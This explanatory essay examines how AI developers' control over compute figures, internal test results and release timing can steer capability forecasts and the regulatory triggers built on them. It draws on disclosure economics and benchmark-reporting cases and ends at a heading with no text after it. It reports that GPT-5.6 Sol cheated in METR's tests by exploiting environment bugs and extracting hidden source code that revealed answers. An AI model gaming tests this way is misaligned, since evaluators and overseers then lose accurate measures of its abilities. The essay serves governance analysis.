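# How AI developers' control of information affects forecasts and the triggers built on them

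## Forecasts, triggers and the facts they depend on

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do particular things, or how likely they are to do them by a given date. Governments and companies use these estimates to plan, and can write rules that take effect when an estimate passes a set level. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold much of the best evidence. They know how much computing power they use, how their unreleased models perform and when they plan to release them. Outside forecasters learn these facts late, if at all. A developer can therefore influence a forecast, and whether any rule tied to it takes effect, by choosing which facts to publish, even if everything it publishes is true.

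A forecast is a stated probability or date for a future event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines forecasting as making predictions by analysing past and present data. The simplest method, trend extrapolation, is to plot some measure of ability against time, fit a line and extend it. Another is to ask each member of an expert panel for a probability and publish the median, the value with half the answers above it and half below. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens, and readers treat a price of 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30%. All of these methods need inputs, the facts and figures used to make the forecast.

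A threshold trigger is a rule that requires an action once a measured quantity crosses a set level. The quantity might be a model's test score or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A forecast trigger requires an action once a forecast probability or a predicted date crosses a set level. A threshold trigger based on a dangerous ability cannot take effect until some model has the ability, whereas a forecast trigger can take effect a year earlier. Both triggers need inputs, but the forecast trigger depends on more facts that outsiders cannot see.

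### One rule from end to end

Under a hypothetical rule, safeguard Y becomes compulsory for every frontier developer if a panel puts the probability that a model will have capability X within a year above 20%. X is the ability to finish, without human help and at least half the time, software projects that take a skilled engineer a month, or about 160 working hours. A model counts whether or not the public can use it. Y is an outside inspection of the security around the developer's models.

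| Step | Facts needed | Who holds them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide what counts as X | The test, and the effort, tools and prompting allowed in it (elicitation) | The drafters choose; developers know best how much the choice matters |
| Find where the best models stand | Current test results | Anyone, for released models; the developer, for unreleased ones |
| Estimate the speed of progress | Dated past results; size and timing of the next training runs | Past results are partly public; the plans belong to developers |
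| Judge whether X arrives within the year, and whether anyone outside will see it | When training ends; when the developer will release the model or its results | The developer |
| Combine the answers and compare them with 20% | Each member's probability | The panel's organisers |
| Apply Y | The security actually in place | The developer, until an inspector visits |

The following example shows how much can depend on a single entry. Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of ten hours, meaning that it completes ten-hour projects half the time, and that this horizon has been doubling every four months. Going from 10 hours to 160 takes four doublings, so the trend reaches X in 16 months. A forecaster whose errors on such dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of four months then gives X about a 16% chance within a year. If the whole panel reasons this way, Y stays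 optional.

Now suppose one company has an unreleased model with a time horizon of 20 hours. Only three doublings remain, and the trend reaches X in 12 months. The same forecaster using the same method gives 50%, so Y is compulsory. The whole difference comes from one unpublished test result. A careful panel would allow for models it cannot see, but it would have to guess how much to allow.

### Three ways to steer it

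A developer that wanted to avoid Y might place people on the panel who report 5% while privately believing 40%. Organisers can partly defend against this by excluding people with a stake or weighting members by past accuracy. The median also helps, because on a panel of eleven, one false answer shifts it at most to the neighbouring answer.

The developer could instead change the outcome by delaying the training run that would produce X until after the year ends. The low forecast would then be correct. Whether the delay counts as evasion depends on what legislators wanted. If they wanted X to come later, the rule has achieved its purpose.

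The remaining method, and the one at issue here, is to control the evidence. The company withholds the 20-hour result and publishes other, accurate results, and an honest panel then arrives at 16%. Excluding biased members would not help, because no member is biased. A better method of combining answers would not help much either, because every answer is based on the same incomplete evidence.

A delayed release changes the outcome of a forecast if the question counts X only once the public has access to it. If the question counts X as soon as any model has it, the delay changes only what the panel can see. This second wording includes models in internal deployment, meaning those used inside the company that built them, whether or not the public can use them. A rule about models in internal deployment covers more of the danger but relies more on what the developer says.

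### What developers know, and why they keep it back

Bengio and colleagues treat information asymmetries as a separate problem from the gaps in scientific understanding of AI. Even if researchers closed those gaps, they argue, policymakers would still lack facts that developers have about a model's training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Outsiders cannot get this information by building comparable models themselves, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues report that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

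Their discussion gives most room to training data. For forecasts of progress, three other kinds of information matter more:

- **Compute:** how much computing capacity a company has, how much it will spend on the next model, and its compute allocation, meaning how it divides capacity between research, training, internal use and customers.
- **Internal results:** the scores of unreleased models, along with the elicitation behind them and the tests that the company ran but did not report.
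- **Release plans:** when the public will get a model or see its results. The time between a model's first use inside the company and that moment is the release lag.

Developers have much of this information before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose at that point, including the expected start and end dates, the expected FLOP, and the expected capability level, with a view on whether it will approach any risk threshold. He argues that reporting all this would not be a burden, since companies must work it out anyway to plan the run. He also points out that the figures can be checked against one another. Scaling laws relate compute and data to performance, so training time, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent, and any mismatch is a reason to ask questions.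 An outsider who gets only one of the figures can't make this comparison.

Developers sometimes publish predictions. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites Google's warning that its Gemini models could reach the company's "critical capability level" for cybersecurity risk within months. Outsiders can decide whether to believe such a warning, but they would need the test results and plans behind it to revise it. The article argues for fuller disclosure of benchmark results, forecasts and risk projections.

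Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. Bengio and colleagues name protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as reasons for not describing training data. Belfield sets out the commercial reasons for withholding particular facts. Rivals can estimate release dates from training dates, and may change their own schedules to release first. Compute is a large part of a model's cost, so a FLOP figure helps rivals estimate the company's costs as well as the model's likely performance. On security, naming the cluster that will run the training could help an attacker choose a target, and a detailed account of its defences could expose their weak points.

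Competition law complicates disclosure because authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive. Belfield argues that the legal concern is about companies sharing such facts privately with each other, and that publishing them or giving them to a government should not raise it. He proposes that companies publish a limited amount and give the rest to trusted bodies such as home governments.

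The commercial objection is hard to remove because, as his own examples show, competitors want to use a compute figure just as forecasters do, to infer a model's likely capability. Publishing a vaguer figure protects the company but also weakens the forecast. Giving the exact figure to a body that competitors cannot consult avoids this problem, but it helps public forecasters only if that body reports something to the public.

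Secrecy can also hide practices a company would rather not defend, and Bengio and colleagues mention the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Outsiders can seldom tell a good reason for secrecy from a bad one, and the motive makes no difference to the forecast. The panel in the invented example arrives at 16% whether the company hid its 20-hour result to avoid an inspection or to keep it from a rival. Motive does matter for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. For example, a company with an honest worry about competitors may welcome a confidential channel.

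### Which triggers exist

The main triggers now in force depend on compute or on test results. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or within two weeks of when "it becomes known that it will be met". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Legislators explained in recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that developers can know before a training run ends whether the model will cross the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. The duty therefore rests partly on a prediction based on the company's own plan. The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, but only if it finds out about the model.

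Triggers based on test results come mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, defining capability levels and the safeguards that each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Researchers call these promises if-then commitments. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) liken the tests to tripwires. They see the commitments as attractive because they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. But they also find that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the companies define the risks, choose the evaluation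 criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. Developers therefore still control the evidence when a trigger does not depend on a forecast.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a forecast trigger. The Code is not legally binding, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and must include at least one tier that the current model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories must justify it, including its assumptions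 and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable must take appropriate measures before proceeding, such as restricting release or adding safeguards, and must reassess the risks. Unlike the invented rule, the measure sets no probability, such as 20%, and no period to define "soon", and it has the same company hold the evidence, make the forecast and decide whether the forecast requires action. The EU's AI Office receives the company's safety framework unredacted and can question the reasoning. Neither the Act nor the Code makes a duty depend on an outside panel's probability or on a market price.

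Governments use probabilities to decide what to prepare for. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. A forecast can therefore determine whether officials plan for a risk, but including a risk in the assessment does not oblige developers to do anything.

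At the third meeting of the taskforce of Code signatories, the Commission considered combining forecasts from across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The article also describes developers' estimates of when they will pass their highest tier as a proposal, although the Code has included them since July 2025. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office turned to monitoring models in real-world use at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. A combined industry forecast would draw on knowledge that no outside panel has, but it would also reflect whatever each company chose to include in its own estimate. Somebody would still have to attach a duty to the forecast before it became a trigger.

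Others doubt that policy should rest on forecasts at all. Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts' estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security measures primarily on demonstrated capabilities, and starting labour-market measures when economic effects such as job displacement or wage changes appear. But as Mengesha and colleagues themselves insist, states need to know who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a threshold, and a demonstration may come too late for that. Developers could also influence capability triggers more than economic ones. Before release, only the developer and those it gives access can demonstrate what a model can do, whereas statistical offices can collect figures on jobs and wages without a developer's help.

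## Selective disclosure: how true statements and silence move a forecast

Selective disclosure means publishing some true information and withholding the rest in order to influence what others conclude. It is a concern in AI because frontier developers often do not meet the conditions that would, in theory, make it ineffective. A developer that met them should gain nothing by withholding a test result from people who know that it has one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

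### Why withholding should fail

Suppose every developer has tested its newest model for dangerous abilities and scored it from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most dangerous), with every score equally likely. Each developer wants forecasters to think its model is as harmless as possible. It can publish its score or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false score.

If every company kept quiet, forecasters would put each model at the average, 50. A company with a score below 50 would then benefit from publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones all have scores between 50 and 100, so forecasters put them at 75. Now the companies between 50 and 75 want to publish too, which moves the estimate for the rest to 87.5. This continues until forecasters treat silence as a score of 100, the worst possible, and only a company with that score has no reason to publish. Economists call this process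 unravelling, and it needs no law or inspector. Under these conditions, the company in the earlier example could not have held the panel at 16% by hiding its 20-hour result, because the panel would have inferred from its silence that it had something to hide.

The argument holds only if outsiders know that the company has a result, can check whatever it publishes, know which results it would prefer to hide, and draw the sceptical conclusion. The company must also lose nothing by publishing.

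In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure does a company no harm. In the example, suppose that publishing a score hurts a company as much as looking 10 points more dangerous would, because rivals learn from it. Companies with scores above 80 now stay silent, and forecasters assume each one scores 90, the average for that group. A company at exactly 80 does equally well either way, because publishing makes it look like an 80 but adds harm equal to 10 more points, and staying silent makes it look like a 90.

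If the cost rises to 30 points, every company above 40 stays silent and forecasters put them all at 70. That estimate is right on average, but the most dangerous model now looks 30 points safer than it is. A company that scores 45 and stays silent because it is honestly worried about competitors looks the same as a company that scores 100. Developers have good commercial reasons for secrecy, as Belfield's examples showed, so forecasters would be wrong to treat every silence as an admission. A developer with something to hide benefits because forecasters can't tell its silence from the innocent silence of others.

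### When outsiders do not know whether a test exists

Companies also keep quiet about facts that no rival could use. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting theorist Ronald Dye offered two theories of why managers withhold nonproprietary information, which he defines as information whose disclosure could not change the firm's future earnings before senior managers' pay. In the theory most relevant here, investors do not know whether the manager has the information, so a manager who is withholding bad news can appear to have no news.

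The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, as outsiders see it before the company says anything. Let q be the probability that the company has run a test that would settle the matter. The company publishes a good result whenever it has one and otherwise says nothing. It therefore publishes with probability q(1 − p) and stays silent with probability 1 − q(1 − p). All the dangerous models are in the silent group, some because the company tested them and hid the result, and others because it never tested them. So:

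P(dangerous | silence) = p / (1 − q(1 − p))

With p at 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the company has tested (q) | How often it publishes a good result | Probability of danger after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 81% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% |

The last row is the unravelling result. In the rows above it, a company that knows its model is dangerous faces a forecast well below 100%. That forecast is still correct for the silent companies as a group. At q = 0.6, out of every 100 models, 42 come with a good result and 58 with silence, and 30 of those 58, or 52%, are dangerous. The forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events to which she gives 52% happen 52% of the time, but she cannot tell which silent companies have bad results.

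Whether silence helps the company depends on where the trigger is set. If p is 30% and the trigger is a forecast of 20%, silence doesn't help, because the forecast starts above the trigger and silence can only raise it. If the trigger is 50% instead, the forecast stays below the trigger when the company is silent, as long as outsiders put q under about 57%. If p is 16% and the trigger is 20%, the forecast stays below the trigger only if outsiders put q under about 24%.

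A company near such a limit therefore has a reason to hide whether it tests at all. If it has publicly promised to test every model before release, outsiders can put q close to 1, and its silence becomes strong evidence. A company may not have finished its tests a month after training ends, but it almost certainly has after a year, so a careful forecaster would raise her probability of an adverse result as the silence lasts, even without new events. A rule can avoid estimating q by treating silence as an adverse result.

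All this assumes that she knows q. If she guesses 0.2 when the true value is 0.9, she estimates a 35% chance that a silent company has a dangerous model, when the correct figure is 81%. She can discover the error only if the truth about those models eventually comes out.

In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model a company manager facing investors who have information of their own. The manager discloses only sufficiently favourable news, but public information can increase voluntary disclosure rather than reduce it. Their theory concerns share prices and may not carry over to forecasts of AI progress. It does give outside forecasters some reason to hope that better evidence of their own would lead developers to disclose more.

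### Choosing a test that will miss things

A company can also choose in advance what it will be able to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can influence others, even if the company publishes every result in full.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation she would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict 30%. The prosecutor can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent. She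 knows exactly how and why he designed the investigation, but she is still right to convict each time, because a defendant it points to is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

The same reasoning applies to a forecast trigger, with the aim reversed. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a costly safeguard becomes compulsory when the forecast probability of danger is above 20%. For a developer that wants to avoid the safeguard, the best test flags 125 of the dangerous models and clears the other 175, along with all 700 safe ones. Exactly 20% of the 875 cleared models are dangerous, so the safeguard applies only to the 125 flagged models, or 12.5% of the total.

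| What the developer does | Forecast probability of danger | How often the trigger takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs no test, and everyone knows it | 30% for every model | 100% |
| Runs a perfect test and publishes every result | 0% or 100% | 30% |
| Runs the weaker test and publishes every result | 20% or 100% | 12.5% |

The developer cannot take this any further, because if the test cleared one additional dangerous model, 176 of the 876 cleared models would be dangerous. That is just above 20%, so the safeguard would apply to all of them.

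In practice, such a test might use weak elicitation and so miss many abilities that a determined user could bring out. Every published result would be accurate, and the forecaster would be calibrated throughout. Her Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, would improve from 0.21 with no test to 0.14 with the weak one. (The score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, so 0 is perfect.) Anyone judging the arrangement by forecast quality would approve of it, although 175 of the 300 dangerous models would escape the safeguard.

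The 12.5% depends on the developer committing to its policy in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender, here the developer, cannot distort or conceal a result once it exists. If the developer could do either, it would prefer to clear a model it had just flagged. Forecasters would expect this and learn nothing from a clearance, so they would return to 30% for every model and the trigger would take effect every time.

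Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the commitment assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Sometimes the law imposes the commitment, as when American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals impose a similar one by considering only clinical trials whose researchers registered the design before enrolling anyone. A developer that publishes its testing protocol and then follows it would be in a similar position, even if it kept the right to withhold results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome stays the same if the audience knows which test the sender ran and can verify anything the sender chooses to reveal, because the audience will then treat silence as bad news. Requiring a developer to publish its protocol therefore doesn't protect the audience if the developer can choose a weak protocol.

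They also prove that no other way of communicating can gain the sender more. So 12.5% is the lowest rate the developer in the example can reach if forecasters are rational, share its starting estimate and know how good the test is. It could reach a lower rate with less careful forecasters. If they mistook a test that clears every model for a reliable one, the trigger would never take effect.

The developer gains because the duty applies in full as soon as the forecast reaches the trigger. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can benefit from persuasion when the audience would not otherwise do what the sender wants, and when a small change in belief would not change what the audience does. A forecast of 30% and a trigger at 20% meet both conditions. The developer lets a few models be detected with certainty, which raises the forecast for those models to 100% but makes the duty no heavier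 than at 30%. This allows the forecast for all the others to fall to the trigger. If the forecast had started at 15%, the duty would not apply, and the developer would do best to keep anyone from learning more.

### Investors and regulators in the same audience

The developer in these examples wants everyone to think its models are harmless. Real developers also raise money, and investors tend to pay more for a company they expect to build powerful systems. A chief executive who tells the public that a much more capable model will arrive within a year may please shareholders but alarm regulators. One might hope that these two pressures cancel out and leave the company with no reason to mislead.

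Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this happens. "Cheap talk" means claims that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can verify. Statements about future progress are often cheap talk, but published test results are not if outsiders can repeat the tests.

Consider a company that may have a powerful model on the way. If it does, convincing investors that the model is coming is worth 10 to it, and convincing regulators costs it 6 in compulsory safeguards. If it does not, convincing investors is worth only 3, because they would leave after a disappointing release, and the safeguards would cost 5. In private, the company would always tell investors that the model is coming and regulators that it is not, so neither audience would have any reason to listen. In public, a company with the model gains 4 by announcing it and nothing by denying it, while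 a company without the model would lose 2 by claiming to have it. Both therefore tell the truth in public, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

Honesty requires more than a conflict between the audiences. The investors' reward must outweigh the cost of regulation when the model is real, and the cost must outweigh the reward when it is not. If a false claim were worth 8, the company without a model would also claim to have one, and nobody would learn anything from public announcements. If the safeguards cost the company with the model 12, it would deny having one, and forecasters would again learn nothing. If neither the reward nor the cost depends on whether the model exists, the company makes whichever claim pays better, unless the reward and the cost are equal.

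For frontier developers, the first kind of failure currently seems more likely. They raise very large sums, and few rules heavily burden a company merely because people expect it to make progress. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to an unsupported claim that a breakthrough is near. A strict forecast trigger would give developers more to lose by making such claims. That might make the claims more honest, or it might lead developers to play down progress they expect.

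The company can also escape the discipline by saying nothing. Suppose that investors will fund it on the evidence they already have, and that regulators will not act without more. If it stays silent, it gets the investment and avoids the safeguards. Silence is worth 10 to a company with the model, which would get 4 by speaking honestly, and 3 to a company without it, which would get nothing by speaking honestly. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has one promotion to give and two candidates. Both stay with the firm as long as he does not reveal which of them will get it, so he doesn't tell them. A developer is in this position whenever its investors need less convincing than its regulators. It might then avoid all public statements about its unreleased models, even if an honest statement would be credible.

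A second audience can also prevent communication that would otherwise work. In another of their examples, a firm could speak credibly to the capital market alone, but a potential competitor is also listening. If the firm cares more about keeping the competitor out than about raising money, investors learn nothing from its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Developers' rivals also hear their public forecasts, so those forecasts could become uninformative in the same way.

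*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested these predictions in a laboratory with 48 Princeton students. A sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message saying one or the other. Receivers then chose an action without seeing the state. The students played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds with two receivers who got the same message. A sender whose messages carried no information would be truthful about half the time.

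In the mutual-discipline game, senders told the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% and 63% with each receiver alone. In the subversion game, adding a receiver with opposed interests reduced truth-telling from 97% to 80%. This fall was much smaller than the theory implies, since messages should have become worthless.

Receivers found the situation harder to understand. In a game where one receiver's interests gave the sender a reason to be honest, 92% of messages were true, but the other receiver acted on them only 17% of the time. These receivers seem to have considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored how the other receiver affected what the sender said. Such mistakes became rarer with practice. A regulator might similarly dismiss a developer's claim even though the presence of investors had made it credible.

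The main limitation in applying the experiment to AI developers is that senders could lie but could not stay silent, so the results do not show how many would have preferred to leave both audiences uncertain. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out confidential evidence. A company can show investors a real test result under a non-disclosure agreement. The investors then have good reason to believe the result, whatever the company says in public.

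### How people respond to silence in practice

The formula for silence assumes that the forecaster notices what is missing and adjusts correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple laboratory game in which senders could choose whether to disclose private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

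If forecasters behave like these receivers, selective disclosure works better than the formula implies. At q = 0.6, a forecaster who ignores silence altogether stays at 30% when the correct figure is 52%. If the trigger is set at 50%, her mistake determines whether the rule takes effect. Forecasters of AI progress may also get less feedback on their mistakes. A laboratory player can learn within minutes what the sender was hiding, but a developer's unpublished result may stay secret for years. Still, the laboratory results may not apply to professional forecasters, who might be more suspicious to begin with.

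Stock analysts offer a test with plentiful feedback, because they learn each company's true profit soon after forecasting it. The company's managers also give them guidance about what to expect. Managers want the announced profit to beat the forecast, which they can achieve by raising the profit or lowering the forecast.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, describe an alleged "earnings-guidance game" in which analysts start with optimistic forecasts and then lower them to a level the company can beat. They examined whether this happens more when managers have reason to sell shares after the earnings announcement, either new shares for the company or their own. Companies that only just met the forecast showed more signs of having guided it down than companies that only just missed it, but the link with share sales is less certain.

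The analysts are part of the explanation. Feng and McVay (2010) found that when analysts who wanted to please management revised their short-term forecasts, they gave its guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified. This made their forecasts less accurate, but on average it helped their banks win the company's underwriting business, the work of selling its new shares or bonds. Forecasters who rely on a developer for early access to its models could face a similar temptation, though the evidence on analysts cannot show that any of them give in to it.

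Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts put the good news they leave out of their earnings forecasts into the text of their reports and their share-price targets, according to the university. Clients get the full picture because they read the whole report, but people who see only the earnings forecast get a skewed one. A trigger based on a single published probability would have the same problem, even if the forecasters had explained their doubts in the accompanying text.

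The timing of guidance matters too. If analysts start high and finish low, the same forecast can be too optimistic in one month and too pessimistic in another, and managers care most about the forecast that stands when they announce results. If officials check a forecast trigger on a fixed date, developers would have a similar reason to publish reassuring results shortly before it and hold back worrying ones until after it.

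American public companies file reports called 8-Ks to announce important events between their regular financial reports, and these filings offer evidence of what companies choose to say about AI. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks filed by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. They used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings from which they could extract enough text. It rated 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. The filings mostly concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results, and they rarely mentioned safety. The largest group came under a heading for voluntary announcements, where companies have the most freedom to decide what to report.

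Strauss and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between the AI risks that companies face and what they disclose. The pattern would appear if companies published good news and withheld bad news, but it would also appear if most of their AI news during those three years was good. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a list of the events that companies could have reported, including those they did not. "Positive" here refers to a company's business prospects, so a filing that announces a powerful new model could be good news for shareholders and also a reason for a forecaster to expect danger sooner.

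The sample also includes few filings from the companies that matter most for forecasts of AI progress. Large technology companies made up only 0.34% of filers. Over nearly three years, Amazon made 14 of the filings, Meta 12, Nvidia 11 and Microsoft 10. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so they did not have to file.

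## Internal results: who runs the tests, chooses the measure and reports the score

A developer decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation, what software to run the model in, which version to test, which runs to count and when to publish. Any of these decisions can change the score a great deal without making it false, though a score still gives the developer less freedom than a press release, because the figure is either accurate or it isn't. The clearest evidence of how much these decisions matter comes from cases where someone published the scores that other choices would have produced.

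### Which runs to count

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 to find its time horizon (METR, 2026). The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

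| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval | Chance of reaching 160 hours within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 20.5% |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 97% |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range | Already reached |

The last column, which is not METR's, applies the forecaster and the 20% trigger from the invented rule. The forecast is only just over the trigger under METR's standard method and far over it under the other two. The statistical uncertainty matters as much as the scoring. Under the standard method alone, the forecast is 2% for a time horizon of 5 hours and 84% for one of 40 hours.

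Each way of scoring these attempts can be defended. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But this may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so that was not a neutral choice. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

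Readers know about the problem because METR published all three figures. A developer that ran the same test privately could have published any one of them and described its method accurately. The lowest would have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a tester can also influence the result when setting up the test.

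### The software around the model

A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, records what has happened and carries out the model's actions. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out.

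The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Changing the harness affects Astra's score more than letting it reason for longer does. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard one.

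OpenAI had argued for such a harness in July. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do.

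The argument is sound for measuring what customers can get from the model, but measuring how fast models are improving requires the same harness throughout. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW had printed it too. That is a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 points came from changing the harness. ARC Prize now reports both results for each model, with labels.

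A developer that wanted its model to look weak could use the same evidence. Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness at low reasoning effort, but 35.2% in the same harness with no reasoning. A company could publish the 17.5% and truthfully add that an independent body had designed the harness.

### The best of many versions

A developer usually ends up with several versions of a new model to choose from. If it tests them all and reports only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high even if every test was fair.

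*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 over the first three months of 2025.

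Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good, and that each measured score was the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. With normally distributed noise, the chance that one version scores less than z standard deviations above the truth is Φ(z), the normal distribution function. The chance that all 27 do is:

P(best score < true score + zσ) = Φ(z)^27

This reaches one half when z is 1.95, and the best score is on average about 2σ above the true score, even though the company has not improved anything.

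Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names to see how much scores vary by chance. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of roughly ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about 22 points too high. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary chance. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this kind of chance.

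The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. The simulations by Singh and colleagues do not settle it, because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new users vote. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its own rules.

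New votes correct for luck, but they do not remove the advantage of a version that a company has tuned to please the voters. Willison (2025) reproduces LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a customised version, optimised for human preference. Meta's high score was genuine, but the version people could download was the ordinary one, which later did significantly worse, according to The Decoder.

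LMArena lets any company test several versions of a model before release. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently. Their proposal is better for forecasting, because readers who know there were 27 attempts can correct for them. In a test for dangerous abilities, the bias would probably be downward. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could run the test 27 times and report the lowest result, which would be about two standard deviations below the true score.

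### Which tests to run, and when to publish

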